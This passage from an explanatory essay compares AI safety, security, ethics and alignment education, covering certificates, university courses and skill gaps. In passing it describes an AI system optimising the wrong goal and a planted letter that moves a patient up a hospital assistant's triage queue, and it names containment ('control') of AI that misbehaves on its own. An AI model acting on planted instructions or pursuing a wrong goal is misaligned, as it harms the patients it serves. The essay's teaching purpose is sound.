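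None of the three certificates has "AI safety" in its name. They cover some of the subject under risk management, but a certificate holder can't be expected to have run an experiment on a misaligned model. The exams rely heavily on multiple-choice questions, though CompTIA adds practical tasks in a simulated setting. An employer therefore can't tell from a pass whether a candidate can write a good threat model or only recognise one.

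NIST's NICE framework, which lists the knowledge and skills needed for cybersecurity work, is broader. Its competency area for AI security includes protecting AI systems from cyberattacks, keeping them contained, and reducing the threat when an AI system or its users have malicious intent. The French textbook calls containment "control". Researchers still argue about whether an AI system can have malicious intent. A security worker with all these skills would have been useful to both OpenAI and Hugging Face in July 2026, but neither exam outline has a separate part on containing an AI system that misbehaves on its own.

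### What each kind of graduate would lack

What students have practised is probably a better guide to their abilities than the title of their course.

| Programme | Word it mainly uses | Who runs it | What students typically produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| CS2023, AI area | Ethics | Computing departments | An analysis of how an application affects society |
| CS2023, security area | Security | Computing departments | A threat model, and programs with their weaknesses repaired |
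| Edinburgh's week 7 | All three | A course in AI ethics | Prompts that expose a filter's mistakes |
| Princeton's seminar | Safety and alignment | Computer science | A presentation on research |
| BlueDot's 2023 course | Alignment | A non-profit | Arguments in discussion |
| Certificates | Security or governance | ISACA, CompTIA and IAPP | Exam answers |

A graduate trained in security could write a threat model for the hospital's assistant and show that a planted letter moves a patient up the queue, but might not know how to estimate how often the assistant misses a rare illness or check its rankings for bias.

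Someone who has taken an alignment course would be better prepared to investigate why the assistant optimises the wrong goal. But they may never have secured a server, handled a stolen password or agreed a disclosure date with a vendor. If their course left out fairness, they might also correct the goal without checking whether the new goal harms the same patients.

An ethics student would be the most likely to ask who agreed to automated triage and how a patient can challenge a decision, but without technical training would depend on others to test whether the system can do what the supplier claims. The holder of a governance certificate would know which documents the hospital needs, but might be unable to tell a convincing test from a weak one. For example, if only 5% of patients were emergencies, a program that labelled every case routine would be right 95% of the time, so a report of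 95% accuracy would not show that the program can identify emergencies.

Few students have time to take degrees in all three fields, but students from each field could share an assignment. A university could give a mixed group one simulated triage assistant and ask for a working attack, the assistant's error rate on letters that contain no attack, a comparison between patient groups, and a recommendation on whether a hospital should use it. The group would have to agree on the recommendation, so the student who developed the attack would have to explain to the others how much it matters.
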